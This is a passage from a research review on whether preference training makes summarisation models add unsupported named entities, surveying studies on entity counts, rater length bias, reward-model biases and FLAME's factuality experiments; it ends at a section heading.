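Steen and Markert come closest to the comparison needed here, although their entity counts include only people. To study gender bias, they took 683 newspaper and news-agency articles and made 20 versions of each, replacing people's first names and pronouns. Seven models summarised all 13,660 versions. Four were specialised models, two versions each of BART and Pegasus, with one version fine-tuned on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and the other on XSum, the BBC dataset that Maynez and colleagues studied. The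 other three were different sizes of Llama 2-Chat, which was trained with RLHF.

| Summariser | Tokens per summary | People named per summary | People named per 100 tokens | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/Daily Mail | 61 | 0.97 | 1.6 | 4.7% |
| BART, XSum | 24 | 0.27 | 1.1 | 51.3% |
| Pegasus, CNN/Daily Mail | 56 | 0.87 | 1.5 | 3.3% |
| Pegasus, XSum | 25 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 33.7% |
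| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 164 | 0.97 | 0.6 | 3.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 164 | 1.55 | 0.9 | 3.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 148 | 1.79 | 1.2 | 1.2% |

The largest Llama named nearly twice as many people per summary as the CNN/Daily Mail version of BART, but its summaries were 2.4 times as long, so its density was lower. Its unsupported share was also about a quarter of BART's. The number of people per summary is therefore not enough to show that the largest Llama over-generates. These results don't rule out that RLHF made the model less faithful, because the study included no version of Llama 2 from before that training, which might have done better still.

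Llama's most frequent unsupported names included Mikhail Gorbachev, Richard Nixon and Boris Yeltsin. Steen and Markert had changed the first names in articles about such people, and the models put the originals back or supplied a first name that the article lacked. In a separate experiment on racial bias, Steen and Markert replaced last names as well, using 612 of the articles. Llama's unsupported share then fell from 3.0% to 2.1% for the 7B model, from 3.0% to 1.3% for the 13B, and from 1.2% to 0.5% for the 70B. BART's share on the CNN/Daily Mail version barely changed. So a good part of Llama's problem probably came from the familiar associations that Hu and colleagues describe, rather than from a general tendency to add detail.

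Early ChatGPT didn't show a surplus of unsupported names in comparisons with human writers either. In *ChatGPT vs Human-authored Text*, Liu and Demberg (2023) asked the ChatGPT of early 2023 to summarize scientific articles for experts and for laypeople. The articles already had human summaries of both kinds.

| Summaries | Source precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human, for laypeople | 78% | 63% |
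| ChatGPT, for laypeople | 75% | 47% |
| Human, for experts | 92% | 61% |
| ChatGPT, for experts | 90% | 49% |

ChatGPT used fewer of the article's entities than the human writers did, and a similar share of the entities in its summaries came from outside the article. Liu and Demberg mark the differences in recall as statistically significant, but not the differences in precision. When the model turned a lay summary into an expert one and back again, both measures fell slightly, precision to 74% and recall to 39%.

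A few studies compare models before and after some kind of tuning, which comes closer to testing the hypothesis. *Zero-shot Conversational Summarization Evaluations with small Large Language Models* (2023) found that the tuned models Alpaca-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct wrote more concise summaries than their base models, with fewer words and word pairs that were absent from the source. The paper attributes this to fewer hallucinations, but a model that copied more from the source would produce the same result. Alpaca had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, so tuning can change how much a model adds even without preference training.

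*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024) offers weak evidence for the hypothesis. It scored summaries of XSum articles with FactKB, an automatic measure of factuality. Instruction tuning lowered the scores of Llama models and raised those of Mistral and Falcon models. This seems to fit the hypothesis, because Llama 2-Chat had RLHF and the first Mistral Instruct model had no described preference stage. But the three families differ in far more than RLHF, and comparing base models with tuned ones does not separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of any later training. The team also had doubts about FactKB, which rated Llama 13B below the smaller 7B, against the trend of the other results. They left FactKB out of the main leaderboard.

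The one recent comparison of base, chat and instruct variants of Llama provides limited evidence. In *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation*, Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026) had six Llama models answer simulated customer complaints. They report that replies from Llama 2 7B contained 1.6% of the complaint's details in the base version and 1.7% in the chat version. However, they had replaced the names in each complaint with placeholders, altered the model's internal activations to control its tone, and restored the names afterwards, so the percentages mainly reflect how seldom the models reproduced the placeholders. The details also included labels for urgency and sentiment. The percentages measure recall, so they don't show whether the models added names that weren't in the complaint.

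Among current models, over-generation seems to depend on the model and the task. In *VoxSumm*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Omni wrote longer summaries with more named entities than the human references, but only when the prompt had no example summaries. With examples, they included about as many entities as the references. Gemma4-12B matched the references with or without examples, and exceeded them only when asked to reason step by step. *VoxSumm* didn't check these entities against the source, so the source may support all the extra ones.

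Summaries of novels show the reverse. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared summaries by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Llama 4 Scout, with those on Wikipedia. The models' summaries had fewer named entities per hundred words on average, and fewer people in particular. The models used more entities when the prompt included the full text of the novel than when they relied on memory. These results would be surprising if chat models padded summaries with names whenever they could.

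Adding entities to a summary doesn't have to add errors. *Key-Element-Informed sLLM Tuning for Document Summarization* (2024) reports that small open models leave out important entities, and it tunes a model to pay attention to key elements. There was a concern that this would cause hallucinations, but on 20 dialogues judged by ChatGPT, the tuned model produced 60% fewer hallucinations than Llama 2 7B. The sample is tiny and the judge was itself an early chat model, but the result suggests that a high entity count isn't necessarily a sign of hallucination.

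### What besides RLHF could explain a difference

If a chat model named more unsupported entities than an instruct model, several ordinary differences between the two could explain it. The studies above include examples of nearly all of these differences.

#### Length

Longer summaries contain more names. Dividing by the number of words only partly corrects for this, because the main names in a long summary appear early and the rest draws on less obvious material. Errors also tend to cluster near the end of long summaries.

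The better remedy is to give every model the same target length and check that the summaries meet it. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2023) did something similar with 100 Indian Supreme Court judgments in *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs*. They split the judgments into pieces of up to 1,024 words and set a target for each piece from the ratio of the expert summary's length to the full judgment's. The judgments average 4,783 words and the expert summaries 932, so the target for a 1,024-word piece is about 200 words.

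Fixing the length of summaries can also hide part of the effect. If preference training makes summaries longer, and the extra sentences introduce unsupported names, then the training caused those names. A researcher should therefore compare the models twice, once with the length fixed and once without. If the difference appears only when the length is not fixed, length is the reason.

#### The base model

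Size and pretraining affect how often a model adds information that isn't in the source. In *HALoGEN*'s manual classification of summarisation errors, 11 of the 17 extrinsic errors came from a single small model, OLMo 7B Instruct. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), GLM-4-9B-Chat scored 93.3 for faithfulness and Qwen3-8B-Instruct scored 92.9. This 0.4-point gap between a "Chat" and an "Instruct" model is smaller than the 2.4-point gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 Instruct models in the study. Only a comparison between versions of the same base model controls for both size and pretraining.

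#### Supervised fine-tuning data

The two versions of BART in Steen and Markert's study have the same architecture and pretraining but were fine-tuned on different summaries. Their unsupported shares were 4.7% and 51.3%. This gap is the largest in this section, and it has nothing to do with human preferences.

The imitation was sometimes literal. The XSum version often attributed newspaper articles to columnists in the BBC's "series of letters from African-American journalists", and named one of them, Farai Sevenzo, 352 times. The CNN/Daily Mail versions instead credited CNN contributors such as Bob Greene and David Frum.

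Comparing one SFT model with itself after preference training rules this out. A smaller problem is that preference training exposes the model to new text as well as to comparisons between answers. A third model, given further supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred answers, would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the comparisons. If this model adds as many unsupported names as the preference-trained model, the text alone is enough to explain them.

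#### Wording and format of the prompt

In Liu and Demberg's study, switching from an expert to a lay audience lowered ChatGPT's source precision by 15 points, compared with a gap of 2 or 3 points between ChatGPT and human writers. Small changes in prompt wording also matter. In *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models* (2024), Llama's consistency scores for legal summaries varied with the prompt. Steen and Markert had to describe their articles as "old" in the prompt because Llama 2-Chat 7B sometimes refused to summarise anything with a date in it.

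Models also take requests in different formats. Llama 2 and Mistral use special markers to set off the user's instructions, and Falcon doesn't. A model given the wrong format may ignore the request or ramble, and rambling tends to add names to the summary. Chrysostomou and colleagues used three differently worded prompts for every document, averaged the scores, and gave each model family its own format. This is a sound design for comparing families. It matters less when comparing two stages of the same model, which usually share a format, but varying the wording is still worthwhile.

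#### Decoding

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate rule, called the decoding method, picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. An unlikely token in the middle of a name can change the name, for example from Bolton to Boston.

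Some settings also penalise words that the summary has already used, which makes a model less likely to repeat names and more likely to introduce new ones. Deroy and colleagues list a presence penalty of 1.0 for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and none for ChatGPT, so the two models aren't fully comparable even with matched lengths. Shrivastava and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.3. Some software also applies such a penalty to words in the prompt, which directly discourages a model from copying names from its source.

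The fix is to use greedy decoding without penalties for all models, then repeat the test with sampling at an ordinary temperature. The repeat is necessary because preference training often concentrates a model's probabilities on fewer tokens. At the same temperature, the preference-trained model may therefore sample unlikely tokens less often than the SFT model, which could make it look better grounded than it is under greedy decoding.

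#### Errors in recognition and matching

False alarms distort a comparison between two models unless both trigger them at the same rate, and a model that rewords names more often triggers more of them. Suppose two models each produce 3 unsupported names in every 100. The one that copies names exactly triggers 1 false alarm, and the one that uses more aliases and abbreviations triggers 4. Their measured shares are 4% and 7%, though the true share is 3% for both.

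People therefore have to check a random sample of names from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, and correct each model's figures separately. The sample should include names the software accepted, since it also misses errors. Steen and Markert checked 20 summaries from each of their seven systems and found that about a third of the software's 40 flags were wrong. But there were fewer than six flags per system on average, far too few to show whether the software wrongly flagged names more often for some systems than for others.

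#### Familiar articles

If a model saw a well-known story many times in pretraining, the names in its summary may come from pretraining rather than from the article. Using recent articles about obscure people avoids this problem. Replacing both first and last names, as Steen and Markert did in their experiment on race, also avoids it, but an article that gives the leader of the Soviet Union an unfamiliar name may confuse a model in other ways.

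#### Sample size

The before-and-after comparison needs many summaries, because unsupported names are fairly rare even in the 2023 results for Llama 2-Chat. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unsupported share from 3% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 5,300 names from each model. At the rate at which Llama 2-Chat 13B named people, that is about 3,400 summaries per model. The number is rather higher in practice, because a model that invents one name in a summary is probably more likely to invent another.

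## What raters and reward models prefer

Entity counts can show that a model adds unsupported names, but not that human preferences taught it to. For that to be the cause, raters must favour summaries with unsupported specifics, and reward models must learn this preference from them. Most of the published evidence is about a related question, usually whether raters or reward models prefer long answers, and is easy to overinterpret.

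### Three preferences that look alike

These are four summaries of the news item about the Mill Road pool.

| Version | Summary | Words | Named items | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The council will close the pool because the town cannot pay for repairs. | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded | The council has decided that it will close the pool because the town cannot pay for the repairs. | 18 | 0 | 0 |
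| Specific | The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road pool because the town cannot pay for repairs. | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Embellished | Helen Ward's council voted on 14 March to close the pool because the town cannot pay for repairs. | 18 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who picks the padded version over the plain one likes length. The padded and specific versions both have 18 words, so someone who picks the specific one likes specifics. Only choosing the embellished version over the specific one would show a preference for unsupported material itself, which probably few people have.

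The hypothesis doesn't require it, because a rater who likes specifics and never looks back at the article will pick either of these versions over the padded one. Supporting the hypothesis therefore requires evidence both that raters like detailed answers and that they don't check them against the article.

Evidence about length is even weaker. A model can lengthen a summary by repeating itself, explaining, including more of the article or inventing things, and only inventing things makes the summary less faithful.

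### How much of the reward is length

*A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), is the best-known study of length. They used RLHF to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to open-ended questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). They then sorted the answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward had risen within each band, since any gain there has little to do with length.

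They also trained models on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. They compared the results using simulated raters built on OpenAI's models.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
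| Win rate against the SFT model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is not very reliable, because ordinary training made the answers so much longer that few length bands contained answers from both models. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers closer in length, the share was 15%.

Raters in the WebGPT data preferred longer answers only slightly, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers had no advantage, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, because it had mostly learned to favor length. Balancing worked much better on Stack, where the resulting model's answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat the ordinary RLHF model's answers in 57% of comparisons.

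On WebGPT, the model trained only for length did nearly as well as the ordinary RLHF model, even though its answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as many. Taking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, so extra tokens alone didn't win the comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty rules out repetitive filler, so the model has to gain length by writing more descriptively. If they are right, a reward for length could produce unsupported specifics even when no rater cares for specifics. They didn't check whether the added description was accurate, and their tasks don't include summarising an article.

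People don't always prefer longer answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that ratings rose with length only until the answers became repetitive. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes from people comparing two answers by models with web search. An answer one unit longer than its rival on a normalised scale had about a 58% chance of winning, but only 54% when the user wanted to look up a fact.

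Experts may not share the preference for longer answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between AI answers to scientific questions. These raters had access to the cited sources. Each standard deviation of extra length was associated with a 1.2 percentage point lower chance of winning, which is not statistically different from zero.

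### Named items at a fixed length

*From Sparse to Dense* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) used a method called Chain of Density to study the effect of adding specifics to summaries without making them longer. GPT-4 summarised a news article, then rewrote the summary four times, each time adding one to three more entities from the article while keeping roughly the same length. Four of the paper's authors each picked their favourite of the five versions for each of 100 articles.

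| Version | Entities per 100 tokens | Share of first-place votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 12.9 | 30.8% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.0% |
| 4 | 15.8 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 16.7 | 15.5% |

The median vote was for version 3, from which Adams and colleagues infer that raters prefer about 15 entities per 100 tokens. That is close to the density of the human-written summaries of these articles (15.1) and higher than that of the summaries GPT-4 wrote with an ordinary prompt (12.2).

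That inference is shaky. The raters compared the five versions only with each other, not with the human-written summaries or the ordinary GPT-4 ones. The most popular version was the second, which is barely denser than an ordinary GPT-4 summary. (According to the paper's text, three of the four raters voted most often for the first version, but its table shows those votes going to the second.) Version 1 may have done badly for a reason other than its density, since the prompt told GPT-4 to pad it with phrases like "this article discusses". The raters also agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance (Fleiss' kappa was 0.112, where 1 is perfect agreement).

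Still, the votes suggest that raters like specifics only up to a point. The densest version got less than the 20% of votes expected if people chose at random. In one example, raters preferred a summary of a cyberattack on the French network TV5Monde that left out the network's reach of 260 million homes and its partnership with the Wallonia-Brussels Federation. A model that kept adding names would eventually lose votes. The toy model doesn't capture this because it assumes a constant reward per entity.

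The instructions required all added entities to come from the article, and GPT-4 as a judge scored every version at 4.96 or more out of 5 for support by the source. The experiment therefore applies only to the specific version of the pool summary, not the embellished one.

A side experiment by Miroyan and colleagues suggests that people's preferences depend on the task. The team compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in an ordinary chat setting, with citations hidden. Neither version had a clear advantage over 544 comparisons. People preferred the version with search for factual lookups, which the team attributes to its precise statistics, dates and names. For text-processing requests, probably the nearest category to summarising, people slightly preferred the version without search, though that difference could be due to chance.

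### Errors that raters miss

Hosking and colleagues directly studied how much raters notice errors. Crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, which included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the prompt, which for a summary means misreporting the article, also lowered the rating, but by much less.

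A further experiment suggests that raters fail to notice these errors, rather than noticing them and not caring. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write in an assertive, cautious, complex or simple style, and collected 1,500 outputs. They then compared the crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful check of 300 outputs, about 60 per style.

| Style | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, authors | Factual error, crowd | Factual error, authors |
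|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 4.1% | 16.7% | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 2.4% | 10.2% | 4.4% | 18.6% |

A confident tone seems to hide mistakes from crowd raters, but complex language doesn't. The crowd reported a third as many inconsistencies as the authors did in ordinary outputs and about a seventh as many in assertive ones. They reported about an eleventh as many factual errors in assertive outputs, although the instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They reported about a quarter of the inconsistencies in both simple and complex outputs, and the complex outputs contained fewer factual errors.

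The percentages from the careful check are rough. With about 60 outputs per style, the difference between 15.2% and 19.3% is only two or three outputs, and the people who did the check had also designed the experiment. The drop in the crowd's reports, from 8.5% for cautious outputs to 2.6% for assertive ones, is based on many more judgements.

These crowdworkers were looking for errors. People who only choose the answer they like better probably catch fewer, which would put the toy model's $q$ below a third in ordinary prose. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores tracked the errors more closely when the same person had just gone through the checklist. Asking raters to check for errors before they choose might therefore be an easy improvement.

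Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall rating. Exact dates can make a summary sound confident, so raters who prefer confidence could end up rewarding invented details, but this is a guess. The checklist asked whether an output misrepresented or changed information from the prompt, but not whether it added details missing from the article. The study shows that raters miss contradictions and false statements, and they seem likely to miss such additions at least as often.

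The closest evidence on unsupported claims themselves again comes from Search Arena. In about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare each claim with the web page cited for it. Raters preferred answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and, almost as strongly, answers with more irrelevant citations (0.27). An answer one unit ahead on either measure has a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

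One would expect this result if users seldom click on the links. But the analysis is correlational, as the team stresses, and a claim with an irrelevant citation may still be true. Users may also have rewarded the appearance of a well-referenced answer rather than the claims themselves. A summary of a single article usually has no citations to create that impression.

Among the researchers who rated answers in Hou and colleagues' data, each additional standard deviation of citations made an answer 3.5 points less likely to win, while a wider spread of sources made it 1.8 points more likely. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, experts also penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. The contrast with Search Arena may be due to the raters having the sources at hand, their expertise, or the kind of question.

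### Popular summaries and faithful ones

*Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) found that the summaries raters liked best tended to be more faithful, the opposite of what we would expect if raters rewarded unsupported detail. For each of five tasks, two graduate students compared pairs of summaries of 50 recent texts. In every task, the students preferred summaries by GPT-4 and its predecessors to those written by people.

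Other annotators then marked hallucinated sentences. In summaries that each covered several news articles, they found 5 in GPT-4's and 62 in the human writers'. The counts were 8 and 13 for single articles, and 5 and 15 for dialogues. GPT-4 had more only when the summary was in a different language from the source, with 16 to the human writers' 15. On average, 40% of GPT-4's hallucinations were extrinsic, compared with 62% of the human writers'.

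So a model trained with RLHF wrote summaries that were more popular and better grounded than the human ones. This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which more popular summaries are less faithful. But raters may have chosen GPT-4's summaries for their fluency, which Pu and colleagues also praise, so the result doesn't show that they rewarded faithfulness. The human summaries were also a weak comparison, since many came from news sites, where the writer of a summary can know things that the article leaves out.

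*Zero-shot Conversational Summarization Evaluations with small Large Language Models* reports a result closer to what the hypothesis predicts. Volunteers rated summaries of everyday conversations by Alpaca, Falcon-Instruct and Llama 2-Chat as more informative and better overall than human-written ones, even though they rated the human-written summaries as more factually consistent.

The raters still penalized individual errors. In a sample of 286 model summaries, the presence of a hallucination correlated at −0.71 with the overall rating. Part of this may reflect a dislike of rambling, because the form defined a hallucination as an irrelevant phrase unrelated to the conversation. The dialogues were also short enough to reread quickly, which may have made errors easier to spot. Raters seem to lower a summary's rating sharply when they spot unsupported material, so most of the risk comes from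 material they miss.

### What reward models add to the raters' preferences

A reward model can exaggerate its raters' preferences or learn ones they don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one quality. A language model rewrote each answer to make it longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote the result to undo the change, so that both versions in the pair carried the side effects of rewriting. For each quality, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

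Four open reward models, all trained on the same collection of preferences, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. Random choice would disagree on about 50%, though the team built these pairs to expose weaknesses. The reward models agreed with people most often on lists, which the models favoured 89.5% of the time and people mostly favoured too. They disagreed with people more often than not on jargon and vagueness.

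The vagueness result is some evidence against the hypothesis. The vague versions made many general claims where the originals made a few specific ones, and reward models preferred the vague versions far more often than people did. If reward models treat summaries the same way, training would push a model towards bland wording rather than extra names. The result may not apply to summaries, because the questions were mostly about research on language processing and came with no article to summarise. Still, it undermines the assumption that a human preference for specifics transfers directly to the reward.

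Length and specific detail are hard to separate, even in a controlled study. In one published pair, the shorter version is a sentence on the benefits of regular exercise, and the longer version adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. A reward model that scores the longer version higher could be responding to the length, the details or both.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 examples from the training data. When only one of two answers was in list form, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, a fairly slight imbalance. On the test pairs, the five qualities had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. A reward model can turn a slight preference in the data into a much stronger one, as happened with length in Singhal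 and colleagues' experiments.

They also retrained the reward models on new pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted quality. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and for vagueness it fell by 22.8 points. Adding such pairs can correct a good part of the bias, although this doesn't prove that the original imbalance caused it.

### Reward models that can see the source

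Lack of support from the source is not one of these five qualities. To detect it, a reward model has to compare the answer with the source, and several newer tests measure whether reward models can do this. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) contains 1,485 pairs of answers to questions that come with retrieved documents. The best of 45 reward models, a critic with 70 billion parameters, picked the better answer 78.3% of the time.

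More recent results are worse. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested 14 open-weight chat models and some specialist reward models on ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark that covers faithfulness, completeness, conciseness and appropriate refusal. Most did only slightly better than chance, and most favoured the shorter answer.

Part of that preference for brevity is an artefact of the scoring method. Franzone and colleagues scored answers with a chat model by adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, so every extra token lowered the score. Specialist reward models produce a score directly and don't have this bias. The result is a useful warning about scoring methods, but weak evidence that the reward models in commercial chat training penalise long answers.

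A reward model that performs at chance on faithfulness, like a rater who never checks the source, doesn't favour unsupported names. But if it also gives higher scores to specific text, it rewards invented details along with real ones. It does little harm of this kind if it scores vague text higher instead. Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish these cases because they don't show the direction of the errors.

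Training on suitable preference pairs helps models stay faithful to their sources. Franzone and colleagues had four models answer 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, sometimes with the relevant passage missing. A language model labelled the answers, and a fixed rule ranked supported answers above unsupported ones and, when the passage was missing, a refusal above any answer. The best training mix, which balanced the lengths of the two answers in each pair and added pairs from outside law, raised accuracy on such cases by up to 25.6 percentage points.

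Other developers now write the check into the reward model's instructions. The reward model in *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) judges each sentence against the source before judging whether it is correct, and has a separate label for sentences that are unfaithful but correct. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) includes a rule that an answer with any invented date, name or event ranks below one without such a flaw, and warns against rewarding elaborate detail that hides errors. *HARPO* (2026) trains a small reward model on summaries and answers with labelled hallucinations, and tests it separately on finding hallucinations and on predicting general preferences. These designs show that developers take the problem seriously, but not how common it is in ordinary reward models.

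### When readers are right to want more

A preference for detail can be reasonable. The specific version of the pool summary tells people which pool will close and when the council voted, in the same number of words as the padded one. Singhal and colleagues grant that length can be a legitimate goal, since a longer answer may be more informative. The researchers in Hou and colleagues' data could consult the sources, and they still favoured answers with content the other lacked, by 4.2 points per standard deviation.

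The objection is right about details from the source, and this is a problem for any attempt to fix grounding by penalising length or counting names. Adams and colleagues' votes suggest that an ordinary GPT-4 summary would often have been better with another entity or two, and such a penalty would remove those entities along with the invented ones. The objection also has some force for true background, as with the legal experts who want a summary to put the main entities in context.

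That argument doesn't apply to invented details, because a reader who wants the mayor's name wants the right name. An experiment could test whether raters want only details the article supports or also want background from outside it. Raters would compare the specific and embellished versions of many summaries, first with only the article beside them and then with the unsupported details marked. None of the studies above made that comparison. If votes for the embellished versions fell sharply after the details were marked, the raters had wanted supported detail but had failed to check for it. If the votes stayed about the same, raters would be knowingly choosing outside background, and a stricter reward would give them summaries they like less.

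## Training experiments in which the model answers from memory

If raters like detail and often miss errors, a model trained on their choices should add detail and make more errors. Researchers test this by comparing a model before and after such training. In most of these experiments, the model has no article to summarise. It writes a biography, answers a quiz question or advises a shopper, and the researchers check its claims against Wikipedia, an answer key or a product list. Most of the results therefore concern factuality rather than faithfulness, and none of the experiments counts named entities.

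### Longer biographies with more errors

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 70B in two stages and measured it after each. The first stage was SFT on 3,200 requests with answers written by people. In the second, the SFT model wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new requests and scored them itself from 1 to 5. The researchers then used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one.

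The feedback came from a model, not from people. Its scoring instructions award points for relevance, completeness and an engaging answer that reflects expert knowledge. They warn against extraneous information but don't mention accuracy.

Helpfulness was measured by how often, over 805 varied requests, GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answer to the SFT + DPO model's. To test factuality, each model wrote biographies of the same 183 people. A program called FActScore split every biography into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The score is the average percentage of correct claims.

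| Llama 2 70B model | Helpfulness (win rate) | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown five examples | – | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| SFT | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| SFT + DPO | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama 2-Chat (Meta's own SFT and RLHF) | 66.2% | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 29.1% | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
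| Factuality-aware SFT + ordinary DPO | 50.4% | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| Factuality-aware SFT and DPO | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

DPO made the model much more helpful by this measure and slightly less accurate. The average biography grew from 1,221 to 1,494 (probably characters), and Lin and colleagues didn't control for length. The longer biographies contained 11.7 more claims, of which 8.2 (70%) were wrong, compared with 56% of the claims in the SFT model's biographies.

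We would see the same numbers if DPO had left the first 48 claims unchanged and the model had then added a dozen more about people on whom it had little other information. Scoring only the first 48 claims of each biography would test this. One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, whom the paper calls a rare name, the SFT model gave a fairly short answer, while the DPO model wrote a detailed biography with many errors. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of the better-known Ji Sung.

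The damage largely disappears on other topics. On 241 factual requests from the helpfulness test, DPO lengthened the answers by more than 60%, yet FActScore rose from 38.6 to 41.6. On a third set of 141 requests, FActScore fell from 54.4 to 52.9, but the average answer gained 6.9 correct claims and only 1.0 wrong one. The number of wrong claims rose on all three sets, but their share rose clearly only for the biographies, many of which are about people the model has little information about. This closely resembles the toy model with a limited source, except that the source here is the model's own memory.

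Llama 2-Chat looks like a more extreme case, with the highest win rate and the most wrong claims. It's also the only model in the table trained on human preferences. But Meta used different SFT data, and Lin and colleagues had no copy of the model from before RLHF, so we can't tell which stage added the errors.

### Unfamiliar facts and a reward for detail

Lin and colleagues identify two causes of the errors: SFT on unfamiliar facts, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, and a reward that is higher for longer and more detailed answers.

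The table suggests that SFT did more harm than DPO. FActScore fell by 8.4 points from the base model to the SFT model, and by another 2.4 points after DPO. But part of the first drop could be due to length, because the base model was copying the format of five examples and wrote much less.

A better test is to change the SFT answers. For the roughly 1,000 requests that required facts, Lin and colleagues replaced the human answers with answers sampled from the base model, which contain only what that model can already produce. This factuality-aware SFT reduced the wrong claims per biography from 26.8 to 19.5 and the correct claims by only about one. The resulting model was as helpful as the ordinary SFT model in a direct comparison. *FLAME*'s first cause therefore has good support.

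More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) trained the base version of Olmo 3 7B on answers rewritten to match what the model could recall. After SFT alone, this model had a higher FActScore than any of the developer's post-trained checkpoints and made about as many supported claims.

Preference training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model less accurate. In a pilot study with Llama 2 7B, Lin and colleagues had the base model write biographies with and without looking things up in Wikipedia. The biographies' FActScore was 55.4 with the lookup and 39.1 without it. They then used DPO to train a model to prefer the biographies written with the lookup to those written without it. Although the preferred biographies were more accurate, the model's FActScore fell from 35.7 after SFT to 23.5 after DPO. Its biographies averaged 34.9 wrong claims, up from 23.7.

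No rater in this pilot rewarded an invented detail. The model seems to have learned to write as if it had looked up the facts, though it couldn't. When Lin and colleagues instead used FActScore to choose the preferred answers from the model's own biographies, the result improved to 41.6. A developer whose raters check every fact could therefore still make a model less factual by training it to imitate one with access to more information.

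As for the second cause, ordinary DPO added 9.2 wrong claims per biography even when the model began with factuality-aware SFT, so the harm from DPO doesn't depend on flawed SFT. Adding about 4,200 preference pairs, in which a program that checks claims against Wikipedia chose the more accurate answer, hardly reduced the wrong claims (28.7 to 28.5) but added nearly two correct ones.

In a further experiment, training the ordinary SFT model only on such pairs raised its FActScore from 44.7 to 47.1, with slightly fewer claims of both kinds. The same algorithm can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on which answers are marked as preferred. None of the 70B models that Lin and colleagues trained matched the accuracy of the base model given five examples.

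### Results from other models

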